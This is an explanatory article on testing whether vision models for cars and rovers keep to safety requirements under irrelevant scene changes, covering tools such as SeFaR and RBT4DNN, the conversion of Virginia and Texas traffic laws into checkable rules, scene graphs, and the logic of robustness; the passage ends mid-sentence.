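# Testing whether vision models keep to safety requirements when the scene changes

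## Testing a vision model against a safety rule

A vision model is a neural network that turns camera images into output the rest of a machine can use, such as the names of the objects in view or a command to brake. Cars, drones and planetary rovers rely on these models, and their developers need to know whether a model follows the safety rules that apply where the machine will operate. One way to test this is to take a scene in which a rule applies, change a detail that doesn't affect the rule, and check that the model's output still satisfies it.

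The law on school buses gives a simple test case. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 46.2-859. Passing a stopped school bus; prima facie evidence*, a driver who approaches a school bus that has stopped to let children on or off must stop until everyone is clear and the bus is moving again. Virginia DMV, the state's motor vehicle agency, tells drivers to stop for flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. A test could start with a frame from a camera behind a windscreen, showing a yellow bus ahead in the same lane with its red lights flashing and a silver car waiting in the next lane under a clear sky. Changing the silver car to green, or the clear sky to cloud, doesn't change the duty to stop. Running the model on the changed pictures shows whether its output still respects that duty. The example is relevant in practice because Waymo's driverless taxis have passed stopped school buses on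 public roads.

### The parts of a test

The ego vehicle is the vehicle that carries the camera and whose behaviour is under test. Its vision model may be one of several kinds. A classifier gives the whole image one label, such as "school bus". A detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. A segmentation model labels every pixel, producing a map in which the bus is one patch and the road another. Other models output driving commands, typically a steering angle and an acceleration, without naming objects. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a testing tool of the same name, usually written SeFaR, and tested three models: a detector for traffic cones and pedestrians on a NASA rover, a segmentation model that marks big rocks on Mars, and a network trained in a driving simulator to output steering and acceleration.

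A requirement is a statement of the form "if precondition, then postcondition". For the bus, it might be "if a stopped school bus with flashing red lights is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, the model shall not accelerate". The precondition is about the scene, so checking it means looking at the picture. The postcondition is about the model's output, and a single line of code can check whether the acceleration is zero or less. The postcondition serves as the test oracle, which is the software engineering term for the rule that decides whether an output passes. A detector would need a different postcondition for the same scene, such as that one of its boxes has the label "school bus". On an empty road the precondition is false, so every output satisfies the requirement.

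The seed image is the original frame. A scene attribute (a "semantic feature" in the technical papers) is a property of the scene that people can name, such as the colour of the neighbouring car or the weather. A perturbation changes one chosen attribute of the seed image and is meant to leave the rest unchanged.

A tester may change only attributes that are irrelevant to the requirement, meaning that changing them cannot alter whether the precondition holds or what the postcondition demands. The silver car's colour is irrelevant to the bus rule, but the bus's colour is relevant because the Virginia statute covers only buses painted yellow. In the SeFaR paper, Mozumder and colleagues give an example of a faulty test in which the perturbation turns the stopped school bus into a sedan. The duty to stop for a school bus then no longer applies, so if the model accelerates and fails the test,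 the result is a false failure.

### The models that make and inspect the pictures

Testers now use generative models for most of the repainting. A diffusion model makes a realistic image by refining random noise step by step. In a text-conditional diffusion model, a written description guides the refinement. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) used a text-conditional model called Flux to generate whole road scenes from the wording of a precondition.

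An image-editing model takes a picture and an instruction, such as "make the car on the left green", and returns an altered picture. SeFaR uses one such model, the diffusion model Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, to make its perturbations. SeFaR instructs the model to keep everything else in the scene the same, but the way the model works doesn't guarantee this.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in words. A tester can ask it whether a picture shows a school bus, or what differs between two pictures. Its reliability varies a good deal with the question. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models averaged 84.2% accuracy at telling whether an object had rotated, but only 37.1% on a task about whether the rotation passed a 90° threshold. Guessing would score 33.3% on the threshold task, and people scored 93.3%. A tester therefore has more reason to trust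 such a model's report that something has turned than its estimate of how far.

### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually summarise a vision model by its accuracy, the share of held-out test images for which the output is right, or by its average error if the output is a number. Suppose a test set has 10,000 road images, of which 20 show a stopped school bus. A model that is wrong on all 20 and right on the rest has an accuracy of 99.8%. Checking the 20 bus images separately would reveal this failure but could miss a less frequent one. A model that fails on one bus image in ten would get 20 independent images all right about one time in eight, since 0.9 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.12.

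A model still needs testing even if it was trained on plenty of relevant images. A driving model meant for Virginia will have been trained on many images of cars following other cars, but Mozumder and colleagues point out that this alone is no evidence that it obeys the law on following distance in new images. They also tested requirements for handwritten digits and faces on pairs of attributes that occur together in under 1% of the images, such as a 7 drawn with very thick strokes. Their digit classifier had a test accuracy of 99.49%. On generated images of five of the six rare combinations, it failed 3% of the tests, about six times its ordinary error rate, and it did worse on the thick sevens. Some of that gap may come from the image generator, because the accuracy was measured on real digits and the tests used generated ones.

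Accuracy can also understate how well a model meets a requirement. In the same work, three classifiers were 85% to 87% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, but passed 93.7% to 99.5% of the tests for requirements such as "if the animal has feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, label it as some kind of bird". A model that mistakes one species of bird for another loses accuracy but still passes this test.

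There is a more basic mismatch. A requirement covers every image in which its precondition holds, so a single bad image breaks it, while accuracy is an average. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, make the corresponding point about error in general. A fixed sample of images does not allow a reliable estimate of the largest error, because the worst cases may simply be missing from it. They replace the sample with a program that renders scenes from between 13 and 69 adjustable parameters (layout, lighting, pose and so on), and define the worst case as

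$$W(\theta) = \sup_{u \in [0,1]^d} \ell(\theta, u),$$

the upper limit of the error ℓ that a model with weights θ makes over all settings u of the d parameters. A search algorithm then hunts for bad settings. When Nugent and Deng ran such a search during training as well, the worst error their strongest search could find afterwards was lower than after ordinary training by a factor of 3.15, averaged geometrically over their tasks. Ordinary training on randomly drawn scenes had left those failures in place.

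### From pixel changes to changes people can name

Researchers first provoked failures by altering pixels. In the classic attack, an algorithm adds noise, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes a classifier output the wrong label. Such attacks matter for security, but in *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) argue that a camera on the road has almost no chance of meeting such tailored noise by accident. They were more worried about accidents like the fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

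Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, a paper presented at a software engineering conference in 2018, moved closer to what a driver meets. They took road images from a self-driving contest run by the company Udacity and altered them in nine ways: brightness, contrast, blur, four geometric changes including rotation, and artificial fog and rain. They ran the altered images through three of the contest's leading models, all of which output a steering angle. Writing down the correct behaviour for every altered image would have been hopeless, so their oracle was a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs for related inputs should compare. Fog should not change where the road goes. The steering angle on the altered image therefore had to stay close to the human label for the original:

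$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}_{orig}.$$

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human label, θₜᵢ is the angle the model predicts for the altered image, MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a tolerance the tester picks.

With λ at 5, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 erroneous behaviours and, on inspection, judged 130 of them to be false alarms. The total depends heavily on the model, the type of image change and λ. One model, Rambo, produced 4,112 of the errors on foggy images alone, and raising λ to 10 cuts the number for rain from 741 to 63. DeepTest also ran into the problem of relevance, because after a rotation of 30 degrees the right steering angle may no longer be the original one. Tian and colleagues therefore filtered out simple changes that moved the model's error too far from its usual level. The three models did not control the brakes,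 so the method as they ran it could not have tested the rule about school buses.

In a 2019 conference paper on computer vision, Alcorn and colleagues varied the object itself rather than a photograph of it. They bought 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck, and rendered each against a plain background. Google's Inception-v3 classifier correctly labelled 77.45% of ImageNet photographs and 83.23% of renders from ordinary viewpoints. With random positions and rotations, the median share of correct labels across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%. The classifier recognised the school bus from the front, but not when the bus was flipped over or too close to the camera. Starting from poses the classifier had labelled correctly, the smallest change in pitch that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees.

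Buses are seldom upside down on the road, so the 3.09% doesn't show how often a model would fail there. The 8 degrees also needs careful interpretation, because the starting poses came from the same random draw and many were already odd. The study did establish that a model can do well on a standard test set and fail over most of the range of an attribute that the test set hardly varies. Other networks failed on many of the same poses. Another classifier, ResNet-50, failed on 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 mislabelled with high confidence, and the detector YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of those tried on it. Retraining a classifier on the awkward poses cut its error to 6.7% on the objects it had trained with, but its error on new objects of the same classes was still 89.2%.

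Later models have closed part of this gap. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, asked models and people to choose between two names for each rotated object, which is far easier than picking one label from a thousand. The best pure vision network scored 70.1%, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7% and people 98.9%. The researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated images because another network got them wrong, and the best vision network scored 82% on the rest. Models still have trouble with new viewpoints when they must recognize a whole place instead of a single object. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna identified every scene shown from the viewpoint it had already been shown, but only 31% of those shown from a new angle, where chance is 25%.

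Rendering gives exact control over an attribute, and the correct label comes with the scene, but someone has to build the scene, and a bus on a plain background looks little like a real street. Image generators can produce more realistic scenes, but with less exact control and no guarantee that the label is correct. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, used Flux to redraw 2,304 real driving scenes in ten styles, including heavy snow, heavy rain and dusk, while keeping the road layout nearly fixed. The overall driving scores of three planners, the models that choose a car's path, dropped by between 5.8% and 10.1% on styles held back for testing. When a frozen general-purpose vision network, DINOv3, supplied the image features, the drop was at most 1.0%. Overall scores don't show which rule is affected. For the planner with the largest drop, the component for staying on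 the drivable area fell from 92.4 to 87.5, while the one for obeying traffic lights went from 99.6 to 99.5. Nugent and Deng are more sceptical of altering existing images. They regard changing viewpoint, lighting or shape automatically while keeping the result physically valid as an unsolved problem with its own failures.

RBT4DNN and SeFaR use such pictures to test models against particular rules. RBT4DNN generates new scenes meant to satisfy a rule's precondition and checks the model's output against the postcondition. SeFaR starts from seed images on which the model already meets the requirement, perturbs one irrelevant attribute at a time, and looks for changes that make the model fail. The driving rules in both papers come from Virginia's traffic code and cover following distance, traffic lights and lanes. Neither paper includes an experiment on the school bus rule.

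## Turning a traffic law into a condition that can be checked

Traffic laws address human drivers and leave much to their judgement. Before a computer can check a model's output against a law, someone has to rewrite the law as a condition the computer can evaluate for each image. In RBT4DNN, Mozumder and colleagues write every requirement in the form "If precondition, then the LC shall postcondition". LC stands for "learned component", their term for the model under test. SeFaR takes its driving requirements from RBT4DNN.

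Requirements in free prose tend to be vague or ambiguous, so the template limits the vocabulary as well as the sentence structure. A precondition may use only terms from a fixed glossary, such as "in front" and "in the same lane", each of which is either true or false of an image or of an object in it. Writers join terms with "and" and "or" and negate them with "no" or "not". Two shorthands keep the sentences readable. When terms are mutually exclusive, using one denies the others, so "black hair" also means not brown, not blond and not bald. When terms have an order, words such as "within" and "beyond" cover several at once. The driving glossary divides distance into bands, and "within 10 meters" is short for "within 4 metres, or between 4 and 7 metres, or between 7 and 10 metres". A requirement can therefore set a distance limit only where a band ends. "Within 8 meters" would need a new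 band and more labelling.

Each term also has to refer to a particular object. Suppose one car is 8 metres away in the next lane and another is 20 metres ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane. One car is within 10 metres and the other is in the same lane, but neither meets both conditions, so a rule about following distance doesn't apply. RBT4DNN avoids this confusion by giving each object in the image its own set of terms.

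Checking a condition requires a way to decide which terms are true of each image. For handwritten digits, Mozumder and colleagues measured thickness, slant and height, and divided each range into intervals with names such as "very thick". For faces and animals, they asked a vision-language model a yes/no question about each term. For road scenes, they used scene graphs, explained below.

### From "reasonable and prudent" to 10 metres

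*Following too closely*, § 46.2-816 of the Code of Virginia, prohibits drivers from following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", given the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the condition of the road, but it doesn't specify a distance. The Virginia DMV advises learners to leave a gap of two seconds under 35 mph, three at 35 to 45 mph and four at 46 to 70 mph on dry roads, and more in bad weather. RBT4DNN instead uses a fixed distance, requiring that the model not accelerate if there is a vehicle in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres.

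This requirement is deliberately looser than the law. Its precondition covers fewer scenes, because Mozumder and colleagues take 10 metres to be shorter than any gap the rule of thumb allows. Its postcondition asks for less, because it forbids speeding up but doesn't require braking. The purpose is to make every failed test a breach of the law. If the law has the form "if P_L then Q_L" and the test has the form "if P then Q", the reasoning is

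$$P \Rightarrow P_L \ \text{ and } \ Q_L \Rightarrow Q, \quad \text{so} \quad P \wedge \neg Q \ \Rightarrow \ P_L \wedge \neg Q_L.$$

The law applies whenever the test applies, and any output that satisfies the law also satisfies the test. An output that fails the test therefore breaks the law.

A model can meet the requirement and still drive badly. At 45 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in three seconds, so a model that speeds up 20 metres behind another car is driving badly, but the requirement doesn't cover that scene. A model that holds a steady 45 mph only 8 metres behind the car ahead also passes, even though the requirement covers that scene.

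The first step of the inference can also fail at low speed. A car travelling at 5 metres per second (about 11 mph) covers 10 metres in two seconds, so below that speed a driver can be less than 10 metres behind another car and still respect the two-second rule. For example, when a traffic light turns green, the ego vehicle might start to follow the car in front once it is 5 metres away. This is normal driving, but the ego vehicle fails the test because it is accelerating with a vehicle in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres. To pass, it would have to wait until the car ahead was more than 10 metres away.

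The obvious repair is to add "and the ego vehicle is moving faster than 11 mph" to the precondition, but this requires another source of information because a single picture doesn't show the ego vehicle's speed. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues use speed in this way in *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*. Their tool, M4PC, checks a car's commands against rules as it drives and alters any that break one. It takes input from the speedometer as well as the camera, so its two rules for stop signs can apply differently to moving and stationary cars.

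M4PC's version of § 46.2-816 uses the same 10 metres but has a stricter postcondition. Acceleration must lie between −1 and −0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the car must brake. This suits a tool that chooses safe commands, but it would make a poor test oracle because it would fail a car following another at a constant 10 mph with a gap of 9.5 metres, which the two-second rule allows.

### The seven driving requirements

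RBT4DNN has seven requirements for driving. In the table, section numbers refer to the Virginia code, *a* is the acceleration the model outputs, and *s* is the steering, where positive means left.

| | Section | If... | then the model shall... |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | § 46.2-816 | a vehicle is in front, in the same lane, within 10 m | not accelerate: *a* ≤ 0 |
| S2 | § 46.2-833 | a red or yellow light controls the ego lane | decelerate: *a* < 0 |
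| S3 | § 46.2-888 | a green light controls the ego lane and no vehicle is in front in that lane within 10 m | accelerate: *a* > 0 |
| S4 | § 46.2-802 | the ego vehicle is in the rightmost lane, outside an intersection | not steer right: *s* ≥ 0 |
| S5 | § 46.2-802 | the ego vehicle is in the leftmost lane, outside an intersection | not steer left: *s* ≤ 0 |
| S6 | § 46.2-842 | a vehicle is in the lane to the left, within 7 m | not steer left: *s* ≤ 0 |
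| S7 | § 46.2-842 | a vehicle is in the lane to the right, within 7 m | not steer right: *s* ≥ 0 |

Whether positive steering means left or right is a convention, and it is easy to get wrong. In less-lab-uva's *Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM)*, the code repository for an earlier tool from the same group, positive means right, so the inequalities for S4 to S7 would test the opposite of the rule if reused there unchanged.

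For most of these requirements, a failed test is weaker evidence of a broken law than it is for S1. S3 requires the model to accelerate on green, but a car shouldn't accelerate if it is already at the speed limit or if a pedestrian is crossing in front of it. An older, narrower rule in the SGSM repository requires only that the car not stop, and it applies only when the car is already moving, its lane is clear, and there is no red light or stop sign.

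S4 to S7 don't account for bends. A car in the leftmost lane of a road that curves left has to steer left to stay in its lane, and S5 counts that as a failure. On a road with only one lane, the car is in the leftmost and the rightmost lane at once, so S4 and S5 together allow only *s* = 0, even on a bend. Few generated images failed any of the four, which suggests that the pictures contained few sharp bends. Testing on winding roads would need an added term such as "the road is straight", or a postcondition based on whether the car leaves its lane, not on how it steers.

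The single-lane case would pass the consistency check that Toledo and colleagues set for M4PC, which requires that whenever the preconditions of two rules hold in the same scene, at least one output satisfies both postconditions. Driving straight ahead satisfies S4 and S5, so the pair counts as consistent. The check rules out contradictions between rules, but it can't show that the output both rules allow is sensible.

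The driving model failed requirement S2 very often, so Mozumder and colleagues looked at a random sample of 30 failing images to find out why. The images showed a red light controlling the ego vehicle's lane, so the precondition held, but the light was far away. A driver who sees a red light 150 metres ahead may reasonably keep going for a while. The researchers concluded that a developer might refine the requirement itself by adding a distance, such as "within 25 meters", to match its intended meaning.

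The braking needed to stop within 25 metres shows what such a limit would do. A car at speed v that brakes evenly to a halt over a distance d decelerates at v²/2d. From 25 mph, stopping within 25 metres takes about 2.5 m/s², a firm but ordinary stop. From 45 mph it takes about 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop on a dry road. A model that still isn't slowing 25 metres from a red light at ordinary town speeds is therefore very likely wrong, so failures of the refined S2 would be far more meaningful. But the refined S2 would also pass a model that reached the 25-metre mark at 45 mph and only then started braking. Nor does the distance limit help with a car already waiting at the light, which fails S2 because its acceleration is zero and S2 requires deceleration. "Not accelerate" would be the right requirement there, but applying it again requires knowing the car's speed, to tell a waiting car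 from a moving one.

The S2 failures were informative because they showed that the rule lacked a condition on distance, which a human reader would have assumed without noticing. M4PC's rule for the same section also has no distance condition.

### How a computer reads a road scene

To find images in which a precondition holds, RBT4DNN needs the lane and distance of every vehicle in each image. It gets these from a scene graph, a data structure that represents a scene as a network. Each node is an object, such as a car, a lane or a traffic light, and each edge is a relation between two objects, such as "in", "left of" or "within 4 to 7 meters". Edges can also record relations that aren't spatial, such as which lane a stop sign controls.

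A program can store the graph as a list of triples of the form (object, relation, object). One special node represents the ego vehicle, and every glossary term describes something relative to it. To produce the terms, the program starts at the ego node and follows the edges outward to each other object, never visiting the same node twice on one path. It then translates each path into a phrase. Mozumder and colleagues give this path as an example:

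- (ego, in, lane1)
- (lane2, left of, lane1)
- (car17, in, lane2)

The ego vehicle is in lane 1, lane 2 is to the left of lane 1, and car 17 is in lane 2. The program therefore gives car 17 the term "in the lane to the left". If the separate distance edge between the ego vehicle and car 17 is labeled "within 4 to 7 meters", the precondition of S6 holds. Some terms depend on what is missing from the graph. For example, the ego vehicle is in the rightmost lane if there is no lane node to the right of its own.

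The same structure lets a developer write a precondition as a calculation with sets. For the rule on following distance, M4PC takes the sets of objects within 10 metres, in the ego vehicle's lane and in front, and checks whether any object is in all three. In the earlier case of the two cars, neither car is in all three sets, so neither meets the precondition.

The idea came from work on monitoring, which aims to catch violations as a car drives. In *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023) described a language for building true-or-false statements over scene graphs and combining them through temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and duration. They applied it to three of the top driving systems on the leaderboard of CARLA, an open driving simulator. On average, each system violated 71% of the properties in at least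 one test. Some of those properties, such as the rule that a car outside a junction may not straddle two lanes for more than 15 seconds, cannot be stated for a single image. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025), from a different group, is an early proposal for using scene graphs to formalise the spatial rules of automated driving.

The SGSM dataset, which supplies the road images for both RBT4DNN and SeFaR, is named after that monitoring tool. The dataset has 10,885 images, each 900 by 256 pixels, from a forward-facing camera on a simulated car in Town05, one of CARLA's virtual towns. Each image comes with a scene graph. RBT4DNN selects the images whose terms satisfy a precondition and uses them to train an image generator to produce such scenes.

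Scene graphs are easy to build in a simulator because it already holds the position of every car and the state of every light. On real roads, a program has to work out the graph from sensor data, and Toledo and colleagues found the existing programs inadequate. One assumed that every road has three lanes, and another didn't detect lanes. M4PC uses a neural network called UniAD to find objects and lanes in images from several cameras, then places them on an overhead map and computes their relations from it. If UniAD misses a car, the graph has no node for it, and a rule about that car will appear not to apply. The simulated data mostly avoids such errors, but it shows only one artificial town.

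### The school bus law as a test

The school bus rule is harder to convert than any of the seven. Until 2011, Virginia's statute made it reckless driving to fail "to stop", when approaching from any direction, "any school bus which is stopped". The word "at" was missing, so read literally, the law punished drivers for not stopping the bus. According to School Bus Fleet's *Loophole closed in bus passing law* (2011), a man who had driven past a stopped bus was acquitted after his lawyer pointed this out. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 325* (2011) reworded the sentence to require drivers to stop their own vehicles. A program that derived its condition word for word from the old text would have got the rule wrong.

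The law differs from state to state. The table compares the Code of Virginia, including its section on bus equipment, *Warning devices on school buses; other buses; use thereof; penalties*, with § 545.066 of the Texas *Transportation Code*.

| | Virginia | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| The bus has stopped on | a highway, private road or school driveway | a highway |
| to pick up or let off | children, elderly people or people with disabilities | students |
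| Driver's direction | any | either |
| Signals | the duty remains even if the bus's warning device is broken | the duty applies when the bus is operating its visual signal |
| Divided roads | no duty if a barrier or unpaved area separates the driver from the bus | no duty if the bus is on a separate roadway; a left-turn lane alone doesn't separate two roadways |
| Other exceptions | beside a school, when an officer or crossing guard directs the driver past | on a controlled-access highway, for a bus in a loading zone where pedestrians may not cross |
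| The driver may go when | everyone is clear and the bus is moving | the bus moves, its driver signals, or the visual signal is off |

The approach that produced S1 also works here. A tester can choose a narrow set of scenes in which both states' laws clearly apply, and then ask for less than either law does:

*If a school bus is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, its stop sign is out, and nobody is directing traffic, then the model shall not accelerate (a ≤ 0).*

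The phrase "in the same lane" rules out divided roads and loading zones. The condition that nobody is directing traffic rules out the crossing guard in Virginia and the bus driver's signal in Texas. The stop sign satisfies the Texas rule because a visual signal means either flashing red lights or a stop sign, according to Texas DPS's *DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety* (2018). In Virginia, an active warning device on a stopped bus is prima facie evidence, which a court will accept as proof that the bus stopped for passengers unless someone shows otherwise.

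A version for oncoming traffic would need its own precondition, with a term for whatever lies between the two directions of travel. The graph queries in the SGSM repository can identify lanes that run the opposite way, but they have no term for a median or a bus's stop sign. A tester would have to define these and work out how to label them.

The requirement omits the word "stopped" because a single image can't show whether a bus has stopped. A bus at rest and one rolling at walking pace can produce the same picture. A model that receives only that picture must give the same output for both, so a test can't fairly require different outputs. Red lights don't show that a bus has stopped either, because Virginia requires a bus to switch on its warning device at least 100 feet before a stop, or 200 feet where the speed limit is 35 mph or more. The stop sign is better evidence, because on buses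 that entered service from July 2007 it must come on automatically when the door opens. It also stays visible, whereas a camera may capture a flashing lamp while it is dark, so that the signal seems to be off.

Other parts of the law depend on facts outside the frame. A child may be standing in front of the bus where the camera behind it can't see, so the picture cannot show that everyone is clear. The duty to remain stopped concerns a stretch of time, and it calls for temporal logic of the kind in Toledo and colleagues' monitoring work. For Virginia it could read

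$$\Box\big(b \wedge e \rightarrow (e \; \mathcal{W} \; (m \wedge c))\big),$$

where b means that a bus is ahead to which the duty applies, e that the ego vehicle is at rest, m that the bus is moving and c that everyone is clear. The box means "at every moment". The W stands for "unless": the car stays at rest for as long as the condition on the right hasn't come true. For Texas, that condition would be that the bus moves, its driver signals or the visual signal goes off. If the signal goes off while the bus is still standing, a waiting driver may go under the Texas section and must stay put under Virginia's. Checking either formula takes a sequence of images and a record of the car's speed.

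The postcondition has a weakness that matters more here than for S1. A car that approaches the bus at a constant 30 mph passes the test because it isn't accelerating, and so does one that changes lanes and goes by at the same speed. "Do not proceed" is closer to what the law means. To express that, the tester needs to know the ego vehicle's speed and write two requirements: if the car is moving, it shall decelerate (*a* < 0), and if it is at rest, it shall not accelerate (*a* ≤ 0). A model that drives past at a steady speed would fail the first. If the model is given only a single image and not the car's speed, the weaker postcondition is the only one that is fair both when the car is moving and when it is at rest.

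A detector only labels what it sees, and the software that receives the label decides whether the car must stop. SeFaR requires the rover's detector to label a person in its path "as a pedestrian". For the bus, the postcondition might be "label as school bus with active signals", which the detector can meet only if its developers gave it such a label. The precondition becomes simpler because the legal exceptions no longer matter. If a school bus has its stop sign out on the far side of a concrete barrier, the detector should still label it correctly, even though the driver has no duty to stop.

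## What it means for a requirement to be robust

Suppose a tester shows a driving model a silver car 8 metres ahead in its lane, and the model doesn't accelerate, which satisfies requirement S1. The tester then repaints the car green and runs the model again. The tester might want the second output to equal the first, or to satisfy S1, or to satisfy S1 provided that the first one did. A model can have one of these properties without having all three.

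X is the set of images the model could receive, and x is one of them. N is the model, and N(x) is its output for x. F is a set of scene attributes, f is one of them, and Δ(x, f) is the image x with f changed. The precondition $\phi_x$ is true or false of an image, and the postcondition $\phi_y$ is true or false of an output. The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ⇒ means "if ... then".

### Invariance, compliance and robustness

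In the SeFaR paper, Mozumder and colleagues take two properties from RBT4DNN and combine them into a third. Invariance means that changing an attribute leaves the output the same:

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall f \in F:\quad N(x) = N(\Delta(x,f)).$$

Compliance means that the output satisfies the postcondition on every image in which the precondition holds:

$$\forall x \in X:\quad \phi_x(x) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(x)).$$

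SeFaR tests the combination, which is the robustness of a requirement. If the model meets the requirement on an image, it must still meet it after the change:

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall f \in F_\phi:\quad \big(\phi_x(x) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(x))\big) \Rightarrow \big(\phi_x(\Delta(x,f)) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(\Delta(x,f)))\big).$$

$F_\phi$ is the part of F that is irrelevant to the requirement.

The table gives the accelerations that four imaginary models output for the silver car and for the green one. S1 allows any acceleration of zero or less.

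| Model | Silver car | Green car | Invariant? | Complies on both? | Robust on this pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.3 | yes | no | yes |
| B | −0.5 | −0.1 | no | yes | yes |
| C | −0.1 | +0.1 | no | no | **no** |
| D | +0.3 | −0.2 | no | no | yes |

Model A always accelerates behind a close car. Its output never changes, so it is perfectly invariant, yet it breaks the rule every time. Model B brakes less hard for the green car but still obeys the rule. Only model C goes from obeying the rule to breaking it.

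Exact equality is too strict for an output such as acceleration, which may shift slightly with any change to the picture, so testers usually allow a tolerance, as Tian and colleagues did for steering angles. But a tolerance doesn't make invariance a better test of safety, because S1 depends on which side of zero the output falls on, not on how far it moved. If the tester accepts changes of up to 0.3, model C passes because its output moved by 0.2, and model B fails because its output moved by 0.4.

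For some requirements, there is no gap between invariance and compliance. If the postcondition is "label as traffic cone" and the model gives each image a single label, all compliant outputs are identical. The gap is widest for requirements like S1, whose postcondition allows a range of outputs.

Invariance is also the wrong goal for a relevant attribute. A driving model should change its output when a traffic light turns from red to green. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found too much invariance in classifiers built to withstand small pixel changes. It used an algorithm to alter images, within strict limits on pixel changes, to try to make people label them differently. The algorithm succeeded in 55% of cases under one kind of limit and 21% under another. On those successes, the classifiers agreed with people less than 58% of the time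 under the first limit and less than 5% under the second. The restriction to $F_\phi$ prevents a test from rewarding this error. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) similarly sorts features by whether they are relevant to the task before choosing what to perturb.

### Reading the nested implication

An "if ... then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The robustness formula nests two such statements inside a third, so each combination of outcomes on the seed image and the changed image makes the formula either true or false.

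| | Changed image: precondition holds, output passes | Changed image: precondition holds, output fails | Changed image: precondition doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seed: precondition holds, output passes** | true | **false** | true |
| **Seed: precondition holds, output fails** | true | true | true |
| **Seed: precondition doesn't hold** | true | **false** | true |

The lower "false" covers cases such as an empty road where the edit adds a car 8 metres ahead and the model accelerates. Such cases can't occur if the attribute really is irrelevant and the edit changes nothing else, because the precondition then has the same truth value before and after the edit.

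SeFaR's experiments stay in the top row. For each requirement, Mozumder and colleagues begin with 100 images that meet both the precondition and the postcondition. The left side of the formula is then true, which leaves

$$\phi_x(\Delta(x,f)) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(\Delta(x,f))).$$

If the change also preserves the precondition, only $\phi_y(N(\Delta(x,f)))$ remains to be checked. The tester runs the model on the changed image and checks whether the output satisfies the postcondition. The algorithm does this in three nested loops, over attributes, seed images and repeated edits of the same seed. Whenever the postcondition fails, it saves the seed and the changed image as a pair.

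The paper's definition of a violation requires the changed image to meet the precondition, but the algorithm never checks this, on the assumption that changing an irrelevant attribute can't affect the precondition. Suppose an edit meant to change only the colour of the car in front also moves the car to 15 metres away. S1 no longer applies, so the formula is true whatever the model does. If the model accelerates, the algorithm wrongly records a violation, and if the model brakes, the algorithm records a pass that is no evidence that the model follows S1. Mozumder and colleagues estimate separately, after generating the images, how many still meet the precondition.

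The choice of seeds matters for the same reason. As the paper generally describes it, SeFaR accepts any seed for which "if precondition, then postcondition" is true, including an empty road on which the model accelerates. Repainting a building in the background would leave the road empty and the model accelerating, yet the algorithm would report a violation of S1. The experiments avoid this by using only seeds that meet both the precondition and the postcondition.

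### Why robustness needs compliance beside it

Every entry in the middle row of the table is true, because a model that already fails on the seed cannot violate robustness, whatever it does on the changed image. Model A accelerates behind every close car, so it fully satisfies the formula for S1.

A less extreme comparison shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose a tester has 1,000 pictures of a close car, makes one edit of each, and tests two models on them. The first model complies on 950 of the originals and on 855 of those after the edit. The second complies on 50 originals and on all 50 after the edit. Measured only on the originals that each model got right, the first is 90% robust and the second 100%, although the second breaks the rule on 95% of all the originals.

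Something similar happened with S2, the rule on red and yellow lights. In RBT4DNN's tests, the driving model often failed S2 when the light was far away. Mozumder and colleagues tested the same model with SeFaR, starting from images on which it decelerated, and found no violations when they changed the background as a whole. Selecting seeds that pass probably favours scenes in which the light is near, so the SeFaR result is encouraging for those scenes but is weak evidence of how the model behaves at red lights in general.

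Robustness is the weakest of the three properties. A model that complies on every image also complies on the changed ones, so it is robust. A model whose output never changes with an irrelevant attribute can't go from passing to failing, so it is robust too. Neither inference works in reverse, as models A and B show.

Every genuine robustness failure is therefore also an ordinary compliance failure on the changed image, and a tester could have found it by running the model on that image alone. Comparing the result with that for the seed image helps identify the cause. If the model brakes behind a silver car and accelerates behind a green one in an otherwise identical scene, the colour made the difference. This conclusion depends on the edit changing only the colour. If the edit also made the car slightly smaller, the model could have failed because the car looked further away.

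### "For all" and a thousand pictures

The formula covers every image in X, every irrelevant attribute and every way of changing it. A test covers only a sample of these, so it can show that a model isn't robust by finding one genuine failure, but it can't prove that the model is robust. In SeFaR, for example, Mozumder and colleagues make 10 edits of each of the 100 seeds, giving 1,000 changed images per attribute, and a model could pass on all of them without being robust.

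The notation hides part of this gap. Δ(x, f) looks like a function that returns one definite image, but the paper describes the operator as non-deterministic. An instruction to change a car's colour may produce a blue car on one run and a green one on the next. Read literally, the formula could even check the precondition on the blue car and the postcondition on the green one, since Δ(x, f) appears twice. A more exact version for seeds that meet both conditions gives the random draw a name, z, and covers every value of it:

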